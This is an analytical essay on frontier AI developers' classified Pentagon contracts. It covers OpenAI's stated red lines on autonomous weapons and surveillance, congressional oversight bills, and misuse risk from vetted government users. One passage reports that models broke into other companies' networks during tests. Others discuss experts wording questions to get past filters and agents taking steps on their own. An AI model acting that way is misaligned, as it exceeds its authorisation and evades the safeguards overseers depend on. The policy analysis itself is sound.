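When Altman announced the deal, he said one of OpenAI's principles was "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). Anthropic had demanded that no fully autonomous weapon operate without "human oversight". Although the two phrases sound alike, a weapon could meet one standard and fail the other.

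Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to a stretch of road to destroy any rocket launchers it finds there over the next two hours. The drone's software classifies a truck as a launcher and fires while nobody is watching the video. The commander signed the order and will be held responsible if the truck was civilian.

The drone satisfies "human responsibility" because the commander is accountable. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* observes that an organisation can assign responsibility after the event, even if nobody intervened before the weapon fired. The Decoder reads Anthropic's demand for "human oversight" as requiring a person to take part in the decision before the strike, so the drone would violate it.

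There is some merit in relying on commanders' responsibility instead of requiring human oversight. The law of war already holds commanders answerable for weapons they can't steer after launch, and an exhausted operator who approves each strike in two seconds may not protect anyone. Oversight can also be minimal, as when one person watches twenty video feeds with a cancel button. But an oversight rule at least puts someone in a position to notice signs that a strike would be a mistake.

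OpenAI's stated red line is stricter than Altman's phrase. It excludes any use of the technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", which would rule out the drone. The contract is the only one of OpenAI's three formulations that it could take to court, and it is arguably the weakest on this point. It forbids the model to direct such weapons independently only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a lawyer could argue that the commander exercised that judgment in giving the order. If so, no policy requires a human at the moment of firing, and the published contract permits the strike.

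The cloud-only rule then has to provide most of the protection. It keeps OpenAI's model off the drone in the example. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", which is persuasive for a drone that has to fly through jamming. The argument is less persuasive for a ship or an air-defence battery with a dependable connection, which could receive its targets from a model in a data centre. In that case, only the safety stack could stop the model from choosing the targets.

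### Google, xAI and the eight companies of 1 May

Another developer accepted the department's terms before OpenAI did. On 23 February, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had agreed to all lawful use of Grok in those systems. Google followed on 27 April by amending its existing contract, according to Tom's Hardware.

The public knows Google's terms only through press accounts, which rely on reporting by The Information. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the two sides agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". That wording is close to Anthropic's and mentions target selection, so it seems to rule out the unattended drone. But Google also accepted that it has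 no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". "Should not" is weaker than "shall not" in a contract, and a supplier without a veto would have trouble enforcing the restrictions.

Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's claim to full discretion. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement, called it "shameful". Google still turns down some military work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

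On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with seven companies, and it added Oracle a few hours later. Its updated release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". A Pentagon spokesperson said some companies were already under contract while others were still finalising the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

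| Supplier | Permitted use | Control of technical safeguards | Known written limits | Oversight section in released contract papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | OpenAI claims full discretion | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where the rules require human control | Yes, but the government redacted all of it |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Google helps to adjust them on request | "Should not" language on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, without a veto | None |
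| xAI | All lawful use | Not known | Not known | None |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection, Oracle | Lawful operational use | Not known | Not known | Not known |

The last column is weak evidence about Google and xAI. The Intercept, which obtained the papers, has OpenAI's contract for classified networks but is still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. Any oversight terms for Google and xAI may be in those documents.

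OpenAI's approach could hardly work for some of the companies also in the May group. Michael told CNBC that the department had signed up open-source suppliers as well as proprietary ones. If a developer publishes its model's weights, the department can run the model on its own computers with whatever filters it likes, or none, so the developer has no safety stack to control.

### Objections to the agreement

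Nobody outside the two parties can check most of OpenAI's claims, because the company has released only extracts and the government has heavily redacted the rest. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national-security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would clarify matters. Mulligan first promised a fuller explanation of the terms, then told a critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Publishing a ban on domestic surveillance would reveal nothing about military operations, though other parts of a classified deployment have to stay secret, and OpenAI has already published the wording it chose to share.

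Mulligan also weakened the company's case with a mistake. When asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, she said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had already told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it bought Americans' location data without warrants. Mulligan later conceded that OpenAI couldn't stop an agency from buying datasets, but said the contract made the ban on mass domestic surveillance binding. According to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, neither she nor Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who defended the deal, could point to the clause that made it binding.

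Another objection is that the limits mostly restate existing law. Tech Policy Press observed that OpenAI appeared to treat legal compliance as a sufficient safeguard, although the department's insistence on "any lawful purpose" implies that some domestic surveillance is legal. In July the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter to the other seven companies that quotes experts on OpenAI's February terms. One of them, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped The Intercept sue for the contracts, found that the weapons language did nothing to constrain the department. Another, Jessica Tillipman, wrote that the government could "drive a truck through" the qualifications on surveillance. The March amendment partly addresses the surveillance complaint but leaves the weapons clause unchanged.

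The published extract of the contract gives little support to OpenAI's reply that the contract fixes laws and policies "as they exist today". The extract cites the January 2023 version of the directive on autonomous weapons in a sentence about testing, but the sentence that limits the use of such weapons refers only to "Department policy", without a date. The natural reading is that if Hegseth relaxed the policy, the limit would relax too.

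The remaining objection concerns refusals, which the redacted section of the February contract on "OpenAI Mission Models" may address. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase "minimal refusal rates" in the disputed document P00003, and that it was and remains "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national-security work. Both statements could be true even if the model refuses much less than the public one, depending on which safeguards OpenAI considers key.

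### Whether the right to run safeguards would last

Barak wrote in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that the true test of the deal would be the safeguards OpenAI builds and its ability to monitor the model, not the contract language. That fairly describes what the company is relying on. But the department can also press OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, so OpenAI needs some right to resist.

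None of the contract language OpenAI has published gives it the "full discretion" over the safety stack that the company says it has. The closest phrase makes lawful use subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", without specifying whose protocols. The redacted section on system oversight may contain the right. If it doesn't, OpenAI has an informal understanding with officials who may not be in office when a dispute arises.

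Government policy has also moved against such a right since February. Trump's June memorandum told agencies to rule out a supplier's power to prevent use, and a supplier that can tighten a classifier at will has something very close to that power. Even on the generous reading, OpenAI keeps its discretion only as long as the government approves. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling adds a legal risk, because it treats restrictions that a developer builds into a model as a possible ground for exclusion. OpenAI faces less of this risk than Anthropic because, by OpenAI's account, the department accepted the safety stack in advance. But that acceptance might not cover a new filter that blocked work the old one allowed.

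The department may never need to issue an order to get fewer refusals. Its engineers test and refine the models with OpenAI's, and users will see each refusal of a lawful task as a defect. OpenAI could gradually train away these refusals, each for a sensible reason, without ever agreeing to "minimal refusal rates". The original prototype agreement runs for two years from the summer of 2025, so the company will also have a renewal to consider.

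Altman gave a commercial answer when he told staff on 3 March that he hoped OpenAI would have the best models, which would encourage the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", as Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) reported. In the same meeting he said that operational decisions belonged to the government. The quality of its models gives OpenAI leverage, but the department has deliberately been reducing its dependence on any one supplier, and Google has shown that a leading developer will adjust its filters when asked. Competition could also help OpenAI a little, because the department has less need to make OpenAI's model accept a refused task if an officer can take it to Gemini or Grok. The safeguard would then do more to keep OpenAI out of work it objects to than to protect the public.

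Some refusals will be easier to keep than others. Few military users need a recipe for a nerve agent, so a filter for such requests would rarely interrupt their work. A filter on targeting or the analysis of bulk data would interfere with work the department wants done every day, and those are the subjects of OpenAI's first two red lines. None of the three red lines covers biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI says only that its safety stack covers "these principles and others", so it is unclear whether the classified deployment has the same biological and chemical filters as the public service.

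## The case for limits set by legislation and outside oversight

Some critics want Congress to set the limits on use, and people outside the contract to check that both parties keep to them. They don't trust the Department of Defense to decide for itself what lawful use includes, and they don't want a company's executives or engineers to decide either. Outsiders currently struggle even to find out what the two parties have agreed.

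### Who gets to see the terms and judge the risks

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 23 March 2026 about the designation of Anthropic. She wrote again on 6 July, after the department had announced its eight agreements for classified networks. In the second letter, Warren (2026) complained that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the department had revealed only that the contracts allow "lawful operational use". She asked for answers to ten questions by 20 July.

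Warren requested the full text of all eight agreements, including wording that either side proposed and dropped. She also asked whether any of the eight companies received narrower terms than the department offered Anthropic in February. The answer would help settle whether the department objected to Anthropic's limits or to the company itself. Other questions concern how officials decide what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is, whether AI helps select targets, how anyone validates the results, and whether the contracts allow incidental surveillance of Americans.

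She distrusts the "any lawful use" standard because the law has gaps. The department buys commercial data on Americans, and no statute prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. She also noticed that the department counted users, prompts and agents as evidence of success, but Congress can't learn about mistakes from those counts.

Senator Warren's questions about contractual guardrails cover only surveillance and autonomous weapons. Congress might therefore get full answers and still not know whether a government variant will explain how to make a nerve agent. Warren also can't compel a reply on her own. Committees can issue subpoenas, but her party will not control them until January 2027.

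The Freedom of Information Act lets outsiders seek government records without relying on Congress. The Intercept and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology used it to sue for the contract papers. A court can order an agency to release documents, but the act lets agencies withhold classified material and trade secrets, so even a successful suit can produce heavily redacted pages.

The released papers also show that, under the agreements, the AI companies would forecast the risks of upcoming models for the department. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute sees a conflict of interest when suppliers report on the dangers of their own products. She calls letting them settle risks with "life-or-death consequences" a "subversion of democratic processes", and wants independent assessments instead. She also doubts the companies' competence, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed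 that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests.

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, also appeals to democracy when he objects to Anthropic's limits. But he would leave the judgment to the executive branch, which is the customer and is in a hurry to deploy. Khlaaf's objection is strongest where a supplier's forecast is used to decide whether its product is safe enough to use. It is a weaker reason to ignore suppliers altogether, because they have seen their models fail in ways that an outside assessor might take months to discover, and the assessor could use that evidence without accepting the suppliers' conclusions.

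The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11, President Trump's June memorandum, replaced a Biden-era policy that came with a detailed framework. That framework prohibited some uses of AI, singled out high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. Trump's memorandum requires agencies to respect civil liberties but gives them little guidance on how. EPIC also objects to the memorandum's reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

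EPIC is right that specific prohibitions are gone, though Trump also ordered a new governance policy, so the published memorandum may not contain all the new rules. President Biden had created the prohibitions with only his signature, and Trump removed them the same way. That is a good argument for putting limits in a statute, which a later president can't rescind alone.

### What present law leaves out

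The European Union has the broadest AI law in force, but Article 2(3) of its AI Act excludes systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of organisation doing such work, including a defence ministry's private contractors. A company that sells the same product to an army and to hospitals must still comply, because the product's purpose is not exclusively military. If the army later lends a purely military system to the police, the act applies to that use.

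A frontier developer's public model stays under the act even if a defence ministry also uses it. A variant built only for the ministry would probably fall outside the act, and that variant is the version most likely to have fewer refusals. Its exclusion is open to some dispute, because the exclusion refers to AI systems, while the act imposes separate duties on providers of general-purpose models.

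California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with CBRN weapons but excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. A developer would still have to report to California on its public model, but if a Pentagon contract required secrecy about a government variant, the contract would override a conflicting duty to publish.

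The Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government's operations, so neither New York's RAISE Act nor Illinois' SB 315 can dictate how an intelligence agency uses a model. Information that states collect from developers could still help Congress if it wants to act.

### What Congress already requires

Congress has mostly asked the Defense Department for information, through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill that also carries measures that would struggle to pass alone. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe in *The NDAA* how lawmakers have added to the reporting duties on autonomous weapons each year. The act for fiscal 2024 required a briefing whenever the department changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on such weapons. The 2025 act added annual reports on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Under the 2026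 act, the department must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive. The notice must be unclassified and give the reasons, but it may include a classified annex.

The 2026 act also requires a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, including their security and compliance with ethical principles. The framework isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, by which time suppliers will have replaced today's models several times.

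A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems will have fewer users. For example, a variant for a few dozen chemical-weapons analysts might answer questions that no other version answers, yet be exempt from the only assessment that Congress requires.

### The bills for fiscal 2027

After the dispute with Anthropic, several Democratic senators proposed legal limits. According to Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, her AI Guardrails Act would require a human to authorise lethal strikes by autonomous weapons and to control nuclear launches, and would stop the department using AI to spy on Americans. Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam want an operator always to be able to override or shut down an autonomous weapon (Office of Senator Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bills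 to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*).

Kirsten Gillibrand's bill has similar provisions and would also ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting. But it exempts semi-autonomous weapons and anything used for defensive purposes. Responsible Statecraft reported that some arms-control experts feared such exceptions could make the bills ineffective. Their worry is reasonable, since the department can describe many weapons as defensive.

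On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft National Defense Authorization Act that would limit military use of AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft largely follows a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill. The draft would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

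Slotkin had expected her bill to go into the committee's starting text, and told NOTUS that this meant both parties agreed on it (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). The Republican majority accepted limits on weapons, but the Arms Control Association found the draft less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The committee also endorsed lethal autonomous weapons in general and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

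The Senate draft might permit the drone in the earlier example, which hunts for rocket launchers while nobody watches the video. The drone would need a working link through which an operator could stop it, but requiring that link doesn't oblige anyone to watch. The draft repeats the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service's Kelley Sayler has explained can mean that a human decides to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Even so, investigators could examine the records of target selection if the drone hit a civilian truck.

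The House text is looser. Basumallik and colleagues write that the committee version would give the department a year to update its policy, with procedures to identify which commanders authorise, supervise and end the use of force. The House bill also creates a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

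Dangerous knowledge receives much less attention than weapons and surveillance. Senate bill S. 4656 lists kinds of "materially concerning model behavior", including greater ability in cyber attack, evasion of safeguards and capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons (GovInfo). The wording suggests a duty to report such behaviour, not a ban on using the model. A reporting duty would still be useful, because a department that knew a new version was much better at weapons chemistry could restrict access to it.

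By early December 2026 none of the proposed limits was law. The House had passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate version over spending and the war with Iran. Negotiators then tried to merge the two versions without a Senate vote. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a package that might include the NDAA along with government funding. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had approved adding restrictions on chip sales to China and expected to release the text within days. Until they released it, the public could not know which of the Senate's limits on autonomous weapons remained.

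### Keeping general-purpose models out of lethal decisions

A more radical position is that models like Claude and ChatGPT have no place in decisions to kill, whoever writes the rules. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that the debate about AI and weapons had focused on hypothetical CBRN dangers and neglected present uses in intelligence and targeting. They concluded that militaries may need to keep their systems separate from commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies adapt for many tasks. Companies train these models on personal data, which can then help find and target people. Adversaries can also exploit the same commercial technology, and connecting it to military systems gives attackers new ways in.

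This stricter view goes beyond Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons, since Anthropic accepted a good deal of targeting work as long as humans stayed involved. It holds that an officer's approval doesn't fix the problem. If a model ranks twenty buildings as likely command posts and the officer has two minutes, he can't reconstruct why the third building is on the list, and he may approve a mistake he had no real chance of spotting.

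Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, sees an ethical problem in life-and-death decisions "determined by an algorithm", according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*. The Red Cross also doubts that autonomous weapons can recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the Geneva Conventions protect. It wants a ban on using such weapons against people (Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026)). But its proposal concerns weapons that select their own targets, so it would not stop a language model from drawing up a target list for a human to approve, which is closer to how the American military uses Claude.

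The complete exclusion also has drawbacks. People make targeting mistakes too, and a model might notice a school on a map that a tired analyst had missed. The model's ability to do unrelated tasks, such as drafting emails, is a poor reason to forbid that check. The argument that models are unreliable also depends on how well a particular model performs, so testing could in principle answer it. The worries about personal data and new routes for attackers would remain even if the model were accurate, so they are a stronger reason for separation.

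Governments have not agreed on a binding rule even for autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two more years working on an instrument that may not be binding. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

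That same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should rest on an AI decision alone. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Bessent did not specify whether a human must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. China's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific military restrictions.

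### Objections and replies

One objection to legislation is that it is slow. The Senate committee finished its draft in June, and six months later its limits still had no legal force. Meanwhile, the department put several more companies' models on its networks. A detailed statute can also go out of date. Michael told a Senate hearing in May that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating" and that he expects it to change more often as threats and technology develop (The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*).

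Basumallik and colleagues suggest giving any strict rule an expiry date of one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit it, and perhaps letting the department waive parts of the directive. This is more practical in the yearly NDAA than in an ordinary law. Such a rule would still arrive late, but it would bind every supplier, whereas a clause that Anthropic negotiates would not bind OpenAI. Michael's prediction of frequent changes supports legislating as much as it counts against it if the department can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes.

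Congress might also consider the question and choose no limits. It might even remove some, because the NDAA could include another attempt to override state AI laws, after negotiators dropped one from last year's bill. Anyone who argues for legislation on the grounds of democratic accountability has to accept that a majority may side with the department. But if members voted on the record against a ban on AI surveillance, voters would at least know who was responsible. At present, officials can rely on gaps that Congress never deliberately created.

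The next Congress looks more favourable to limits. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, whose bill supplied most of the Senate's language, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee (Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026)). If negotiators drop the limits now, he could bring them back next year, though Trump could veto the resulting bill. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any AI laws uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)).

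Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. A law against using AI to profile Americans means little if the work happens on a top-secret network that nobody outside can inspect. However, members of the armed services and intelligence committees can see classified material and question officials in private. They also control the department's money. But they often lack technical staff who could tell from a log whether a model had been answering questions it shouldn't.

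The department's inspector general has cleared investigators and a legal right to the department's records, so the office could read logs that a supplier can't. For instance, it could sample the risk scores that Claude Gov records and check whether anyone had followed up on the worst ones. But the defence secretary may stop an inspector general's inquiry into intelligence or operational plans on national-security grounds, as long as he explains the decision to Congress. The president can also remove the inspector general, as Trump did with Robert Storch in January 2025.

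Congress can also question the suppliers, who know what they built even if they can't see how the department uses it. That may be getting harder. Banner and Backbone reports that an executive order in November told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work. Companies can still answer, but the administration has already designated one AI supplier a security risk after a public argument, so others may be careful about what they tell a committee.

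## Does a government customer lower or raise the risk of misuse?

Selling a frontier model to a defence or intelligence agency can make some kinds of misuse less likely and others more likely. People who might misuse the model include a hacker with a soldier's password, a scientist with a grudge, an agency head who orders something illegal, and a spy who copies the weights. A safeguard that stops one of them may not stop the others.

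### Four routes to harm

An outsider who wants help with a nerve agent can open an account on a public service in minutes, under a false name. The model's refusals, the misuse classifiers and the account monitoring are then the only safeguards left. The same person would have to steal a password, compromise a contractor or persuade an employee to help in order to reach a government model. If the model is on an air-gapped network, they would also need someone inside the building. These barriers make entry much harder, but the supplier may have relaxed the refusals and filters because of them, so an outsider who does get in may receive help that the public model would refuse.

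An insider already has a valid account, but her employer has checked her background, knows which prompts are hers and can limit what she sees to what her job requires. In a government deployment, these controls often replace some refusals and filters. Such a deployment also has far fewer users than a public one, but some of them work with dangerous pathogens or chemicals.

Vetting and logging do little to prevent misuse by the institution itself, because the staff are following orders and the agency keeps the logs. The Army's monitoring of civil-rights and anti-war groups during the Vietnam War was misuse of this kind. The safeguards that still apply are the model's trained refusals, the contract's limits and oversight by courts, Congress and inspectors general. If an agency uses the ordinary public service, the supplier can also see its traffic and suspend its account. A sale for a classified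 network removes that check, and a looser contract or a government variant of the model removes further safeguards.

The last route is theft or leakage of the weights. A thief can strip the safeguards from any stolen copy, so losing a government variant may be only a little more dangerous than losing a public model, mainly because the thief has less retraining to do. A variant trained on specialist or classified material could be worth more. A sale adds more risk by putting copies in more places, each with its own administrators and weaknesses.

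### Are vetted users safer than the public?

The best reason to trust government users more than the public is that their employer knows who they are. A person banned from a public service can come back with a new email address. A government analyst who asks how to spread a nerve agent in an underground station leaves a record of the question on a work account under her own name, and she could lose her job and her clearance if she can't explain why she asked.

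Filters tuned for the public would mostly obstruct legitimate work by biodefence specialists. If the filters block too much, some specialists may turn to a personal account or a freely downloadable model, leaving their employer with no record of that use. A model that helps specialists build a better detector or treatment could also reduce the harm from attacks by anyone.

On the other hand, some government users could do much more damage than most people. A member of the public who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a model usually still lacks a laboratory, the starting material and practical experience. A biodefence scientist may have all three, so the answer to one difficult question could be all they still need, and a model with relaxed safeguards would provide it. The scientist also knows which questions look normal in their field, which makes it hard for a reviewer to spot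 one asked for a harmful purpose.

Logging deters only people who expect someone to read the logs, and outsiders don't know how often anyone in the government reads Claude Gov's risk scores. Most vetting takes place before a person gets access, so it can miss people who change afterward.

Whether a vetted group is safer than the public depends on how much vetting and logging reduce the number of malicious users, and on how much more harm the remaining ones can do than malicious members of the public.

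### A calculation with invented numbers

The inputs in this example are invented. The expected number of attacks in a year is the number of users, times the share who intend an attack, times the chance that such a person succeeds with the model's help, times the share the safeguards fail to stop.

| Group | Users | Share with intent | Chance of success | Share not stopped | Expected attacks a year |
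|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service with safeguards | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Biodefence staff without safeguards | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| General defence portal without safeguards | 1.3 million | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0013 |

An expected 0.001 attacks a year means one attack every thousand years on average. On these numbers, a thousand biodefence staff without safeguards pose as much risk as a billion members of the public with safeguards. Among the billion are 100 people who intend an attack, but the safeguards stop 99 of them and the last one almost certainly fails. Only one person a century in the biodefence group intends an attack, but that person faces no safeguards and has a one-in-ten chance of success.

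Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in any one of them makes the result wrong by the same factor. The comparison therefore depends mostly on the inputs that nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten, and the share of people with intent is the most uncertain of these. The table uses a pessimistic guess, that a biodefence specialist is a hundred times more likely to plan an attack than an average member of the public. Somebody who trusts vetting would reject that guess. If specialists are only as likely as everyone else, their figure falls to 0.00001, a hundredth of the public's.

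The share not stopped also matters because the supplier and customer can change it. If the general portal kept the public filters and they worked equally well there, its figure would fall from 0.0013 to 0.000013. Most clerks and supply officers never ask about pathogens, so the filters would rarely get in their way. Removing biological safeguards for everyone on such a portal looks like a mistake under almost any assumptions. The choice is harder for specialists, because the same filters would block their work and an expert could probably word questions to get past them.

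Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that the unguarded variant reaches the public. The 100 people with intent would then face no safeguards, and the expected number of attacks would be 0.1. Multiplying that by the 1% chance of a leak gives 0.001 expected attacks, which equals the whole risk from the biodefence staff and doesn't depend on how honest they are. At a 10% chance of a leak, the figure would be 0.01, more than everything in the table combined.

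With the 1% leak included, the total is 0.0043, compared with 0.001 for the public service alone. The public service continues after the sale, so government users add to the total even if each is safer than the average customer. The sale would lower the overall risk only if the agency's defensive work prevented more attacks than the sale made possible. That is quite possible for biodefence, but the formula does not include such benefits.

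The formula also counts attacks that would have happened without the model. If the malicious specialist had an 8% chance of success on his own and a 10% chance with the model, only the two extra percentage points are uplift, and the biodefence figure falls to 0.0002. A novice who starts with almost no chance owes nearly all of his success to the model. Experiments are needed to measure how much current models help experts and novices, but an expert's skill can lower the risk that the model adds as well as raise it.

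The formula assumes that each user is an independent risk, so it doesn't fit institutional misuse, where an order from the top can direct a whole office toward the same purpose on the same day.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

The best-known case of a biodefence insider suspected of an attack is the anthrax attack of 2001. That September and October, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US Department of Justice concluded in its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had posted the letters alone.

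By 2007, investigators believed they had used genetic analysis to trace the spores to a single flask, RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and maintained. They then checked the alibis, laboratory notebooks and computers of the people with access to it, and ruled out everyone but him. They also cited the hours he had spent in the laboratory shortly before each mailing, his skill with the necessary equipment and his fear that his life's work would fail. Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

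The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), an outside review requested by the FBI, found the genetic link weaker than the investigators had claimed. The committee agreed that the spores belonged to the Ames strain and had not been genetically engineered. It found that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask but did not prove it. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen separately, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. Even if the flask was the source, someone must have grown a new batch from it and purified the spores.

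The committee concluded that science alone could not determine where the anthrax came from. It did not assess the rest of the criminal evidence or take a view on anyone's guilt. The FBI's case against Ivins may still be right, but it depends more on the conventional evidence than the Justice Department suggested.

The attack is relevant even if the FBI named the wrong man, because the attacker probably got the spores from a laboratory, directly or through someone else. The Ames strain came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and went first to the Army's laboratory and later to research laboratories around the world. According to the US Department of Justice, nobody has recorded another natural outbreak. However, the National Research Council noted inconsistent traces of the strain's DNA in samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme, and asked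 for a fuller review. An insider is therefore the most likely explanation, but not the only one.

The case is less helpful on skill, because the committee found no scientific basis for judging what expertise the attacker needed and thought the preparation might have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. The example's one-in-ten chance of success for a specialist therefore can't come from this case. Its figure for intent can't either, because a single attacker might represent one in 10,000 people with similar access or one in 100,000, depending on how many laboratories and years one counts.

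The records of Ivins's career are more informative about vetting. A court-ordered panel studied his medical files after his death and, according to CBS News' *Panel*, found a long psychiatric history that would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance. He left this history off his medical forms but named his former psychiatrist on disclosure forms, and the background investigators neither interviewed her nor read her records. The panel's findings call for some caution because its chairman had advised the FBI during the investigation, and warning signs are easier to see in a man the government has already blamed. But not contacting the psychiatrist was a vetting failure whether or not Ivins sent the letters.

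The attacks also did not quickly lead to tighter controls. CBS News reported that the military gave Ivins a security clearance in September 2004 and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. He kept access to the Ames strain until November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house. The problem went beyond one employee. ProPublica described reports from a lawsuit by a victim's family that portrayed security at the time as spotty and access to anthrax as wide.

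Access records proved useful only years later. Once investigators had settled on the flask, the records let them concentrate on a small group. The records also helped clear Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the laboratory who had become publicly known as a person of interest in 2002, because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. Logs of a government model could likewise narrow a search and protect innocent staff, but they would prevent an attack only if someone noticed the warning signs in time.

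The Ivins case dates from 2001, and procedures have had a quarter of a century to improve. It still shows that a clearance is weak evidence about a person's intentions, which is a reason to keep some checks on what specialists ask and to have a person review the results. No language model was involved, so the case doesn't show that a model would help a scientist like Ivins.

### The size of GenAI.mil

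The example's figure of 1.3 million portal users comes from the Pentagon, which gave it for GenAI.mil in May 2026, five months after the portal opened. By early July, the department's AI chief was claiming 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. In September, an official reported more than two million users in a single week (Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

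The portal's invented figure would rise from 0.0013 to 0.002 with two million users, and to 0.003 if all three million intended users joined. The uncertainty about intent or safeguards is far greater than these increases. But millions of users can't resemble a small team whose members know one another. The portal's models handle sensitive unclassified information, so users may not need the kind of clearance required for access to secrets.

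The table also shows the worst case for the portal, in which it has no safeguards. The models there may well keep most of the public filters, and the work the department describes gives little reason to remove the biological ones. Vincent reported that the department's version of ChatGPT supports document-heavy work on planning, policy, logistics and administration. A chemical-weapons analyst could get a separate account with looser settings while everyone else kept the standard ones.

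That separation will matter more as the portal grows. If the department extends the portal to classified networks and installs one permissive model for everyone there, millions of people could gain access to answers that only a few need. The custom agents also complicate logging, because when an agent runs a chain of tasks, a reviewer may have to work out whether the employee asked for a suspicious step or the agent took it on its own.

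### Leaked access and stolen weights

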